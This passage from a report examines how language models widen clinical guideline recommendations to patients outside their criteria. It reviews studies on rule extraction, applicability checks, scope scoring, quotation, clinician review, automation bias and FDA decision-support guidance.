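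Gupta and colleagues did not count how many of the missing components were eligibility criteria. The model also hallucinated a single rule from the guidance on pancreatic cancer, replacing a general CT scan with the specialised type mentioned nearby. The paper calls this overgeneralised, but the rule still covers the same patients and only the test has changed.

Statements without an "if–then" form often produced no rule. Most were general remarks, such as that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain scan. A note that a guideline does not apply to some group could easily produce no rule either, because panels tend to write such notes as background.

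A faulty rule is easier to find than a faulty answer, because a clinician can read through 40 rules. Correcting a rule also corrects every later answer that depends on it. *GuideSkill* (2026) converts guidelines into procedures that a model can run, but does not include review by clinicians. Its developers automated the whole process so that it would scale, and acknowledge that having physicians check the results could improve them.

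#### Rules and missing facts

The logic language in the NICE study treats any fact that is not in the program as false, which can cause two kinds of error with guidelines. If nobody has measured a patient's LDL cholesterol, "LDL above 190" counts as false, and the program gives the statin recommendation to someone who may be just like D. If nobody has estimated the ten-year risk, "risk of 10% or more" also counts as false, and the program withholds the recommendation without reporting that anything is missing. Gupta and colleagues recognise the problem and want clinicians to separate absent, unknown and explicitly ruled-out conditions before anyone uses the system in practice.

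Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, built VerClin, a system that checks whether guidance applies to a patient. A model converts each piece of guidance into triggers and exclusions, and converts the patient's conversation into claims, each tied to the words that support it. A program then gives every condition one of four values: supported, contradicted, both (when the evidence conflicts) or unknown. A trigger that requires several conditions holds only if all of them are supported, and fails if any is contradicted. When an unknown could change the result, a model rechecks the evidence and the program recalculates.

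VerClin handles exclusions more permissively than the five steps above.

| Evidence about an exclusion, when a trigger holds | Result in VerClin |
|---|---|
| The exclusion applies | The guidance is blocked |
| The evidence conflicts | The match stays unresolved |
| There is no evidence either way | The guidance still matches |

The last row is a reasonable compromise, since records rarely list the diseases a patient does not have, and requiring proof that each one is absent would block nearly every recommendation. But a patient whose LDL has not been measured would get the statin recommendation. The system would be safer if it asked about missing facts that a simple test could supply.

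After the matching, models in the roles of different medical specialists label each match as applicable, partially applicable or not applicable. VerClin keeps the guidance if at least one specialist labels it applicable or partially applicable. This rule works poorly for a recommendation whose criteria must all be met. B meets five of the six statin criteria, so a specialist might choose "partially applicable", and that one vote would keep guidance that does not cover B. The program should already have rejected B on age, provided that the conversion preserved the age limit.

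The lenient rule suits VerClin's purpose. Fan and colleagues want it to flag dangerous possibilities that a model might dismiss as unlikely, such as a blood clot in the lung of a man with chest tightness after a 13-hour flight. Considering an extra danger usually does less harm than overlooking one. That reasoning is much weaker for a recommendation to start a long-term drug.

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med (part) |
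|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 37.6 | 41.2 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with retrieved guidance | 45.7 | 69.9 | 90.5 |
| VerClin | 50.4 | 74.4 | 90.5 |

VerClin beat ordinary retrieval on two of these three benchmarks and tied on the third. When the researchers stopped the model from re-examining unknowns, its score on HealthBench Professional fell by 8.65 points, which suggests that strict rules alone leave too much unresolved.

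These scores measure the general quality of answers, so they do not show how often VerClin withheld guidance from patients outside its criteria. VerClin's rules came from the benchmarks' own guidance and marking criteria. Fan and colleagues then refined the rules using failures on the same benchmarks, so they describe the results as fitted performance.

The specialist step rejected 13.0% to 20.1% of matched guidance written for other cases, and at most 1.1% of guidance written for the case in question. It should reject more of the former, but models produced the labels and no clinician checked them. Nothing checks the final answer either. GPT-5.2 receives the accepted guidance with an instruction to include it, but could still omit one of its limits.

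#### Training the rules into the model

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, used guideline rules during training instead. Their method, GUIDER, rewards a model for a correct answer and adds a bonus if its written steps resemble paths through the guideline. On a cancer benchmark, GUIDER scored 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for following the guideline, about three points above the best comparable method on each.

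A model trained this way is given only the patient's case, not the guideline. The training may make it better at comparing patients with criteria, but it is not an applicability check, because nobody can see which text the model relied on. The method also doesn't cover choosing the right guideline, so it would not prevent the misattribution in D's case. When a panel changes an age limit, developers would have to retrain the model.

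### Scoring whether a question is in scope

Other methods run before the model writes anything and determine whether it should answer. Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, built one for a RAG system on women's health. An embedding model converts the question into 1,024 numbers, and a small network reduces these to a single score, the energy. Low energy means the question resembles those the guidelines can answer. If the energy is above a set threshold, the system abstains or passes the question to a person.

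The network was trained to give low scores to 100,000 questions generated from obstetrics and gynaecology guidelines, and high scores to two other kinds of question. The easy ones came from general medical exams and a reading comprehension dataset, while the hard ones were the original questions with terms from another specialty swapped in, such as "prostate" for "uterus".

On the hard questions, the energy score reached an AUROC of 0.961, which is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-scope question gets a higher energy than a randomly chosen in-scope one. A conventional classifier reached about 0.95, and a simple measure of distance to the nearest known questions reached 0.855. On the easy questions, the distance measure was almost perfect (above 0.998), so even a simple method can detect questions on unrelated topics.

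A method with an AUROC of 0.961 can still make many errors. Assuming the paper defines the measure in the usual way, the energy method let through 23.5% of the hard out-of-scope questions at the threshold that lets through 95% of in-scope ones. The conventional classifier let through 33% to 36%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used.

Shankar and colleagues want to prevent errors such as applying a pregnancy protocol to an adult who is not pregnant, which would be overgeneralisation. Their hard questions do not test for this error, because they change the specialty, for example by swapping "uterus" for "prostate", and leave the patient's eligibility unchanged. A one-digit change in a patient's age would probably barely alter the energy, just as it barely alters a search.

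The USPSTF statement covers people aged 76 and older, so a correct scope score would mark patient B's question as in scope, and the system should go on to report the I statement rather than abstain. Scope scoring could still be a useful first filter, since it is fast and does not need the model to draft several answers. Shankar and colleagues have not yet tested it in a complete system or with clinicians, and they say the threshold may need adjusting in use.

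### Selecting and quoting the guideline's text

Some developers stop the model from rewording the guideline. In *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026), a model first selects the most relevant guideline from a list. It then receives the guideline's text with numbered lines and returns only the numbers of the lines that answer the question. A program copies those lines into the answer, so the answer cannot contain an invented dose or threshold.

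Ive and colleagues had three clinicians rate the answers to 96 questions about a London hospital's acute care guidelines. The clinicians judged 95.8% of the answers relevant and 62.5% "just right" in length and content. No answer had a major omission, though 29% contained unnecessary material. The researchers also asked for the smallest safe set of sentences, with the safety-critical ones labelled. These answers were shorter, but 16.7% had a major omission.

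A model that copies lines from a guideline will not lose a recommendation's limits through rewording, provided that it selects the lines that contain them. Copying does not check whether those lines apply to the patient, so D's clinician could receive the graded statin sentence word for word even though it does not cover D.

The instructions in *SafeLLM* make overgeneralisation more likely. When no guideline fits the question perfectly, the model must select the closest one, and when it is unsure about a line, it must include it. It has no way to answer that the guidelines do not cover the case. Ive and colleagues wrote these instructions to avoid omissions, and they work well for questions such as which blood tests to order. Most of the 96 questions are of this kind and do not describe a particular patient. Adding "not covered" as a permitted output would be a small change, but someone would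 have to test how often the model used it wrongly.

#### Quotations that do not support the claim

A second approach lets the model write its own sentences but requires an exact quotation after each claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about four American guidelines, including the 2026 cholesterol guideline. A program checked that each quotation appeared in the source, and another model judged whether it supported every detail of the claim. Two people labelled a sample of 70 claims and agreed closely with the judging model.

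| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotations fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

The claims often went into more detail than the quotations given to support them. Most of the details missing from the quotations were supported elsewhere in the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When a model searched those sections, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

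The study also counted two errors related to this report's subject. "Scope inflation" means a claim describes a wider population than its quotation does, for example by extending advice about people with diabetes to everyone. "Strength inflation" is much the same as certainty inflation. Across all 14 models, 115 of 7,049 quoted claims (1.6%) had inflated scope and 293 (4.2%) had inflated strength.

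The 1.6% rate is low, and it is one of the few direct measures of how often models widen a guideline's population in writing, but it may be an underestimate. Each faulty claim received only one label, so a claim that both added a detail and widened the population could have been counted only as an added detail. The judge also compared each claim only with the passage the model quoted. If that passage omitted the age range, a claim that omitted it too would have passed. The researchers wrote only questions that the guidelines could answer, and they note that models might do worse when the evidence is missing.

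If the answer about B quotes the graded sentence in full, "40 to 75" appears on the screen next to a question about a 79-year-old, and the clinician has a fair chance of noticing that the patient is too old for the recommendation. For D, the answer would have to quote the note on the population, which a model searching for text to support a statin would probably not select.

### Making the model state the population and strength

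The cheapest check is a prompt. A developer can require the model to fill in a short form before it gives any advice:

- the population the recommendation covers, quoted from the guideline;
- each exclusion, and where in the guideline it appears;
- the patient's value for each criterion, or "not recorded";
- the strength of the recommendation and the certainty of the evidence;
- a verdict: covered, not covered or cannot tell.

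This puts steps 1 and 2 of the check into the answer, where a reader or a program can inspect them. Some evidence suggests that such instructions work for strength. In the endoscopy study, for example, the revised prompt produced better-calibrated answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, telling models that their quotations must support every point of a claim helped most of them, but a gap remained.

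A model that states the criteria may still fail to apply them. The MEGA-CDP benchmark had models set out their steps through a guideline before reaching a conclusion, and Chen and colleagues scored how far those steps departed from the reference path (0% is a perfect match). GPT-5.4 followed the path most closely, departing from it by 28.4%, but reached the right conclusion in only 63.1% of cases. Qwen3-235B-A22B departed by 41.2% and was right in 75.8%. The two models differ in many other ways, but the comparison is a good reason to have a program compute the verdict from the form. If the model has entered "40 to 75" as the guideline's range and "79" as the patient's value, ordinary code can determine that the patient falls outside the range.

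### The cost of false flags

Every check misses some patients who fall outside a recommendation's criteria and wrongly flags some who meet them. Suppose clinicians ask a system 1,000 questions, and in 100 of them the patient is outside the criteria. A check that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900 raises 90 correct flags and 90 false ones. If the model would have overgeneralised for all 100 patients and each flag withholds the answer, the check cuts the number of overgeneralised answers from 100 to 10. It also withholds 90 answers for patients the recommendation does cover.

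The share of false flags depends heavily on how many patients are outside the criteria. The next table uses the same check each time.

| Patients outside the criteria, per 1,000 | Total flags | False flags | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 116 | 98 (84%) | 2 |
| 100 | 180 | 90 (50%) | 10 |
| 300 | 340 | 70 (21%) | 30 |

A check that performs well in a test with equal numbers of covered and uncovered patients can therefore raise mostly false alarms in a clinic where nearly everyone is covered. Hospitals need to estimate what share of their own patients the guideline covers before they can tell how many flags to expect.

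Developers can usually make a check stricter or more lenient. Suppose a stricter setting catches 95 of the 100 uncovered patients but flags 25% of the 900 covered ones. It misses five patients instead of 10 and raises 225 false flags instead of 90, which adds 27 false flags for each extra patient caught. That could be worthwhile for a drug with serious side effects, but is hard to justify for a repeat blood test.

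The energy-based method is relatively lenient. If it worked as well on eligibility criteria as it did on swapped specialties, which is doubtful, its published threshold would raise about 122 flags, 45 of them false, and miss 23 or 24 patients.

A false flag also does less harm if the software helps the clinician resolve it. When the only problem is that the record doesn't show whether the patient meets a criterion, the clinician can answer one question and get the recommendation. A flat refusal does more harm, as with the fixed rule that kept the prostate screening system from recommending a test for a 72-year-old at high risk. If the software shows which criterion failed and the value it found in the record, a clinician can overrule a mistaken flag in seconds, though someone still has to look at all 180 flags.

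## What clinicians and guideline authors can check

Clinicians who review those flags need to know what to look for, but many papers on medical language models end by asking clinicians to validate the output without describing how. An overgeneralised recommendation is sensible for the patients it was written for, so a clinician who reads only the answer may not notice the error. The clinician has to go back to the guideline and take five steps.

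1. Open the recommendation that the answer cites.
2. Read the description of its population, which may be under a separate heading.
3. Compare each criterion with the patient.
4. Look for a statement that excludes the patient's group or declares the evidence insufficient.
5. If the treatment still seems right, record it as the clinician's own judgement.

Suppose a model has told patient B's clinician that the USPSTF recommends a statin with grade B.

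| Step | What the clinician finds |
|---|---|
| 1. Open the recommendation | A graded sentence that covers ages 40 to 75 |
| 2. Read the population | Two exclusions, for high LDL cholesterol and familial hypercholesterolaemia |
| 3. Compare | Every criterion holds except age, since B is 79 |
| 4. Look for a gap | An I statement on starting a statin at 76 or older |
| 5. Record | No recommendation to follow, so any prescription is an extension |

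If B and the clinician decide on a statin, the clinician could write in the record: "USPSTF makes no recommendation on starting a statin at 79 (evidence insufficient). Started after discussion because ten-year risk is high. Few trial data over 75." The conditions for a justified extension apply to this note as much as to a model's answer. If the clinician wrote only "statin per USPSTF", the next doctor would probably assume the matter was settled, and a language model that later processed the record could repeat the error.

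For patient D, a clinician who stopped after the first step would miss the exclusion and approve the answer. Patient C takes the longest to check, because the clinician can see at once that C is too young but has to read the whole document to be sure that no other part covers a 35-year-old. At 240 words a minute, a NICE guideline of average length takes about 40 minutes to read.

### Review in sixteen Kenyan clinics

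*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined what clinicians did with a model's advice in ordinary practice. Penda Health, a private network, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its staff are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently. From July to September 2024, clinicians could click a button in the patient's record to send the notes, without identifying details, to GPT-4o. They did so in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. A panel of Kenyan doctors then reviewed 1,469 of these, comparing the clinician's first notes, the model's advice and the final notes.

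| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advice fully or mostly aligned with local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
| Advice contained a hallucination | 50 | 3.4% |
| Advice contained an actively harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| Clinician changed nothing in response to the advice | 917 | 62% |

The 62% figure counts clinicians who left their own notes unchanged, not those who accepted the model's advice without checking it. They may have read the advice and disagreed, found that it matched their plan, or ignored it. The panel found no risk in the first notes in 803 records, so there was often little to correct. But in 420 records clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan, and in 362 of those the model had given helpful guidance.

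The first and third rows describe the same set of answers. Only 14 answers failed to align with the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 answers with a harmful recommendation were also counted as aligned. These 101 were not all overgeneralisations, because some were only "mostly" aligned and the harms included missed diagnoses as well as wrong treatments. Still, a reviewer who checked only whether the advice matched a guideline would have passed most of the harmful answers.

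One of the hallucinations looks a lot like overgeneralisation. The model flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It applied a standard threshold that does not suit people at that altitude, although it did not attribute the threshold to a guideline.

Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This comparison is probably an unfair test of how well clinicians tell the two apart. The researchers audited the most serious cases and found that many were judgement calls and that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who kept the original plan could appear to have adopted harmful advice without changing anything, whereas beneficial advice counted only if the clinician made a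 change. Even so, 67 harmful recommendations appeared at least partly in the final notes, though follow-up found no patient who came to harm.

The study can't show how well clinicians would carry out the five steps. GPT-4o relied on its training and did not search the local guidelines, so the system did not show clinicians the relevant text. Only 14 of the 1,469 patients were 60 or older, so the study included very few people like patient B.

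#### The trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same clinics, run from April to July 2025. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a new version of the tool, which ran automatically and graded its alerts by severity. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study in the same network, describes the alerts as green, yellow and red. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.55 to 1.08) was also consistent with no effect.

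The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision to follow or ignore it justified in only 284 cases. At most 232 of the 716 unjustified decisions were outright refusals, so at least 484 came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. Perhaps they followed one part of a good recommendation and left out another.

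The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes. A clinician might complete the five steps in that time if the statement is short and the patient is like B, but not if the guideline is long and the patient is like C.

### Why reviewers miss this error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to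 NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Blinded reviewers scored physicians' diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% in the group given unaltered AI advice and 73.3% in the group whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference, averaged over all six cases, was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores in the three unaltered cases, the average drop in the other three would be about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

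*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a traffic-light colour. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (1.4 to 13.9).

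The traffic light may work less well against overgeneralisation. If the rating models had all learned a shortened version of the statin recommendation, they could all rate the answer about B as accurate, and the clinician would see a green light. A software flag that shows which criterion was not met would be more useful, because the clinician can check that criterion.

Both trials tested diagnosis, where a wrong answer often conflicts with something in the case, but an overgeneralised recommendation may not conflict with anything in it. The answer about B fits the case and cites a real recommendation, so only someone who knows or checks that the recommendation stops at 75 would notice the error.

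Doctors who prescribe statins every week may well know this. Clinicians from other fields are less likely to know it and have more reason to ask a model. If the person who asked the question is the only one who checks the answer, the clinicians who most need the model's help will be the least able to catch its mistakes.

The first four steps, though, mostly take careful reading and little specialist knowledge. A hospital could ask the reviewer, before accepting the advice, to find the sentence in the guideline that covers a 79-year-old. Someone who has never prescribed a statin can discover that there is no such sentence. Deciding whether to treat B anyway does take expertise, and a non-specialist should ask a colleague at that point.

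### Conditional strategies for lung cancer

Software can also make review easier by keeping the conditions in the answer. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes MedGPT Clinical Explorer (MCE), a system built for this purpose. It produces a "conditional strategy" that lists the possible treatments, the conditions that must be met before each can go ahead, and what to do if they are not.

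They chose 100 difficult cases and recorded which of five "gray-zone" attributes each one had.

| Attribute | Cases |
|---|---|
| Guideline recommendation unclear | 74 |
| Interacting factors prevent direct use of a standard pathway | 63 |
| Major conflict from other illnesses or limits on treatment | 47 |
| Timing or choice of strategy could greatly affect the outcome | 45 |
| Documented disagreement about the decision | 1 |

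The first two attributes overlap with coverage gaps, but a recommendation can be unclear and still cover the patient.

A 68-year-old patient had a suspected recurrence of lung cancer after surgery. The patient also had interstitial lung disease, which scars the lungs, and needed continuous oxygen. Treating the tumour could damage the lungs irreversibly. MCE ranked conservative local radiotherapy first, made more intensive treatment conditional on further tests, and gave palliative radiotherapy or supportive care as the fallback. It also listed which test results should move the patient from one option to another.

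To evaluate the system, 20 senior doctors wrote six requirements for a good strategy in each of 40 cases. Then 250 physicians from 98 institutions each wrote strategies for nine cases, three unaided, three with retrieved reference material and three with MCE. AI judges scored each strategy from 0 to 100 on how fully it met the requirements. The adjusted averages were 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with retrieval and 66.3 with MCE.

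Retrieval and MCE used the same knowledge base, so the 5.2-point gap between them (3.5 to 6.9) probably comes from how MCE organised the information. The gap was widest, at 8.6 points, for possible treatments and their conditions. A model that overgeneralises drops these conditions.

Non-specialists may gain the most from MCE. In cases where only the lung cancer was complex, MCE's lead over retrieval on treatments and conditions was 9.0 points for physicians at general hospitals and 0.4 points for those at specialist hospitals. But the specialist estimate is very uncertain (−13.2 to 14.1), and no difference between hospital types remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

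MCE did less well when Wang and colleagues changed the conditions of a case. Of its answers to 48 such scenarios, 13 met all six requirements for coherence, 23 needed clinical review and 12 had at least one clear gap, most often in the prerequisites for a treatment, the order of steps or the fallback. This part of the study is closest to the matched pairs proposed earlier, and its results are a good reason not to trust a strategy just because it includes conditional steps.

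A high score also does not guarantee that every important condition is present. When the researchers deleted targeted content from strategies, the score fell in 20 of 36 tests but rose in 15. Two thoracic surgeons were more consistent, though they did not always agree. Of the 120 outputs they rated, one found 74 acceptable for clinical discussion and the other 81, and both accepted 71.

The researchers had used all the cases to develop or evaluate the system, and did not record which parts of MCE's output the physicians read or rejected. They also did not test whether the strategies attributed advice to guidelines correctly. A conditional strategy could help a clinician with the third step of the review, but the clinician would therefore still need to open the guideline.

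### What guideline authors can change

Clinicians could review advice faster if the criteria were all in the first place they look. The USPSTF could put the whole population into the graded sentence, for example like this:

> A statin is recommended for adults aged 40 to 75 with no cardiovascular disease, no known familial hypercholesterolaemia, an LDL cholesterol no higher than 190 mg/dL, at least one cardiovascular risk factor, and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10% or more (grade B).

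This wording is clumsy, and panels have good reason to keep recommendations short. But a retrieval system that found this sentence would retrieve every criterion with it, and D's clinician would see the exclusion at the first step.

The panel could also list the groups for which it makes no recommendation, directly under the graded sentence:

- adults under 40: no recommendation, research needed;
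- people aged 76 or older who do not take a statin: evidence insufficient;
- people aged 76 or older who already take one: not addressed;
- people with familial hypercholesterolaemia or an LDL cholesterol above 190 mg/dL: excluded, see other guidelines.

If the guideline listed the groups that a recommendation does not cover, C's clinician could find that statement, and so could a search system. No panel can foresee every group, so the recommendation would not necessarily cover a patient whose group is missing from the list. The Semmelweis Framework's rule on stating "no recommendation" would provide the reason for each entry.

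The same framework also sorts recommendations into four classes by their evidence. Class I has direct comparative evidence. Class II has indirect comparative evidence, for instance from studies that enrolled different patients, and the panel must label it as indirect. Class III has evidence from patients without a comparison group, and class IV has only case reports, reasoning about mechanisms or the panel's own experience. Nagavci and colleagues have panels assign a class to each recommendation rather than to each research question, so the recommendation to use a treatment can be class I while the recommendation on when to give it is class IV.

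A class II label would show a clinician at the fifth step that the recommendation already extends the evidence. Without the label, a reader may not be able to tell. Nagavci and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of organisations that use GRADE also rely on expert opinion when evidence is scarce, although GRADE does not formally recognise expert opinion as a separate basis for a recommendation.

#### Criteria that software can read

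A panel could publish its criteria as data alongside the text. Developers would then not have to extract them from prose, a step that lost some components when the NICE cancer guidelines were converted. The panel could also decide what software should do when a fact is missing. Part of the file for the statin recommendation might look like this:

| Criterion | Permitted value | If the record has no value |
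|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 to 75 | Ask |
| Ten-year risk | 10% or more | Ask for the facts needed to calculate it |
| LDL cholesterol | No higher than 190 mg/dL | Ask for a test |
| Familial hypercholesterolaemia | Not known to be present | Treat as absent |

The last column contains clinical decisions that developers currently have to make for themselves, and a panel is better placed to make them.

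Panels already produce some of this material when they define the PICO for each question, which includes the population. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents do much of the work of updating a guideline. The system drafts the PICO, but experts have to verify it because it determines the scope of the recommendation. On 12 questions from NICE eye guidelines, the drafts scored 0.79 for similarity to the original without expert correction and 0.83 with it. The AI drafts were therefore close, but a draft with the wrong age limit could still score well.

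*GUIDE* also shows a risk of having models check one another. Two agents extracted data from each study, and the system called in an expert when they disagreed. Only 2% of the extracted data was wrong, but the errors were all missing numbers, and none raised an alert because the check looked only for mismatches. If two models both left an upper age limit out of a recommendation, the same check would miss the omission. Someone on the panel would have to compare the finished file with the full guideline.

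### What the US regulator expects

US law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the fourth is that the developer must intend health professionals to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January.

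According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet the last criterion, the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should provide relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. An answer about patient B that displayed the recommended age range, B's age and the I statement would fit this advice well.

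However, a developer could describe the software's patient population accurately without giving the population for each recommendation it cites. The label "for adults in primary care" would be correct for B but would not help B's clinician notice the age limit. The criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, but the trials of automation bias suggest that physicians who are free to consult other sources will not always catch an error.

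The 2026 guidance is more relaxed than the 2022 version it replaced. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* reports that the description of the software's approach now only has to let the intended user understand the basis of the recommendation. The FDA will also generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single option, if that option is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other criteria. This exception is awkward when a model may have overgeneralised a guideline, because a clinician told to prescribe B a statin still needs to check whether that is the only appropriate option.

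Software for time-critical decisions is still less likely to be exempt, because the FDA sees a greater risk of automation bias when clinicians have too little time to consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical. The guidance covers only software for health professionals, so it does not apply if B asks a chatbot directly.

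Mondaq's *A Busy Day In The (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the guidance does not specifically mention AI. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Clinicians and guideline authors could usefully propose that such software be required to display the eligibility criteria for every recommendation it cites, next to the patient's values for those criteria.
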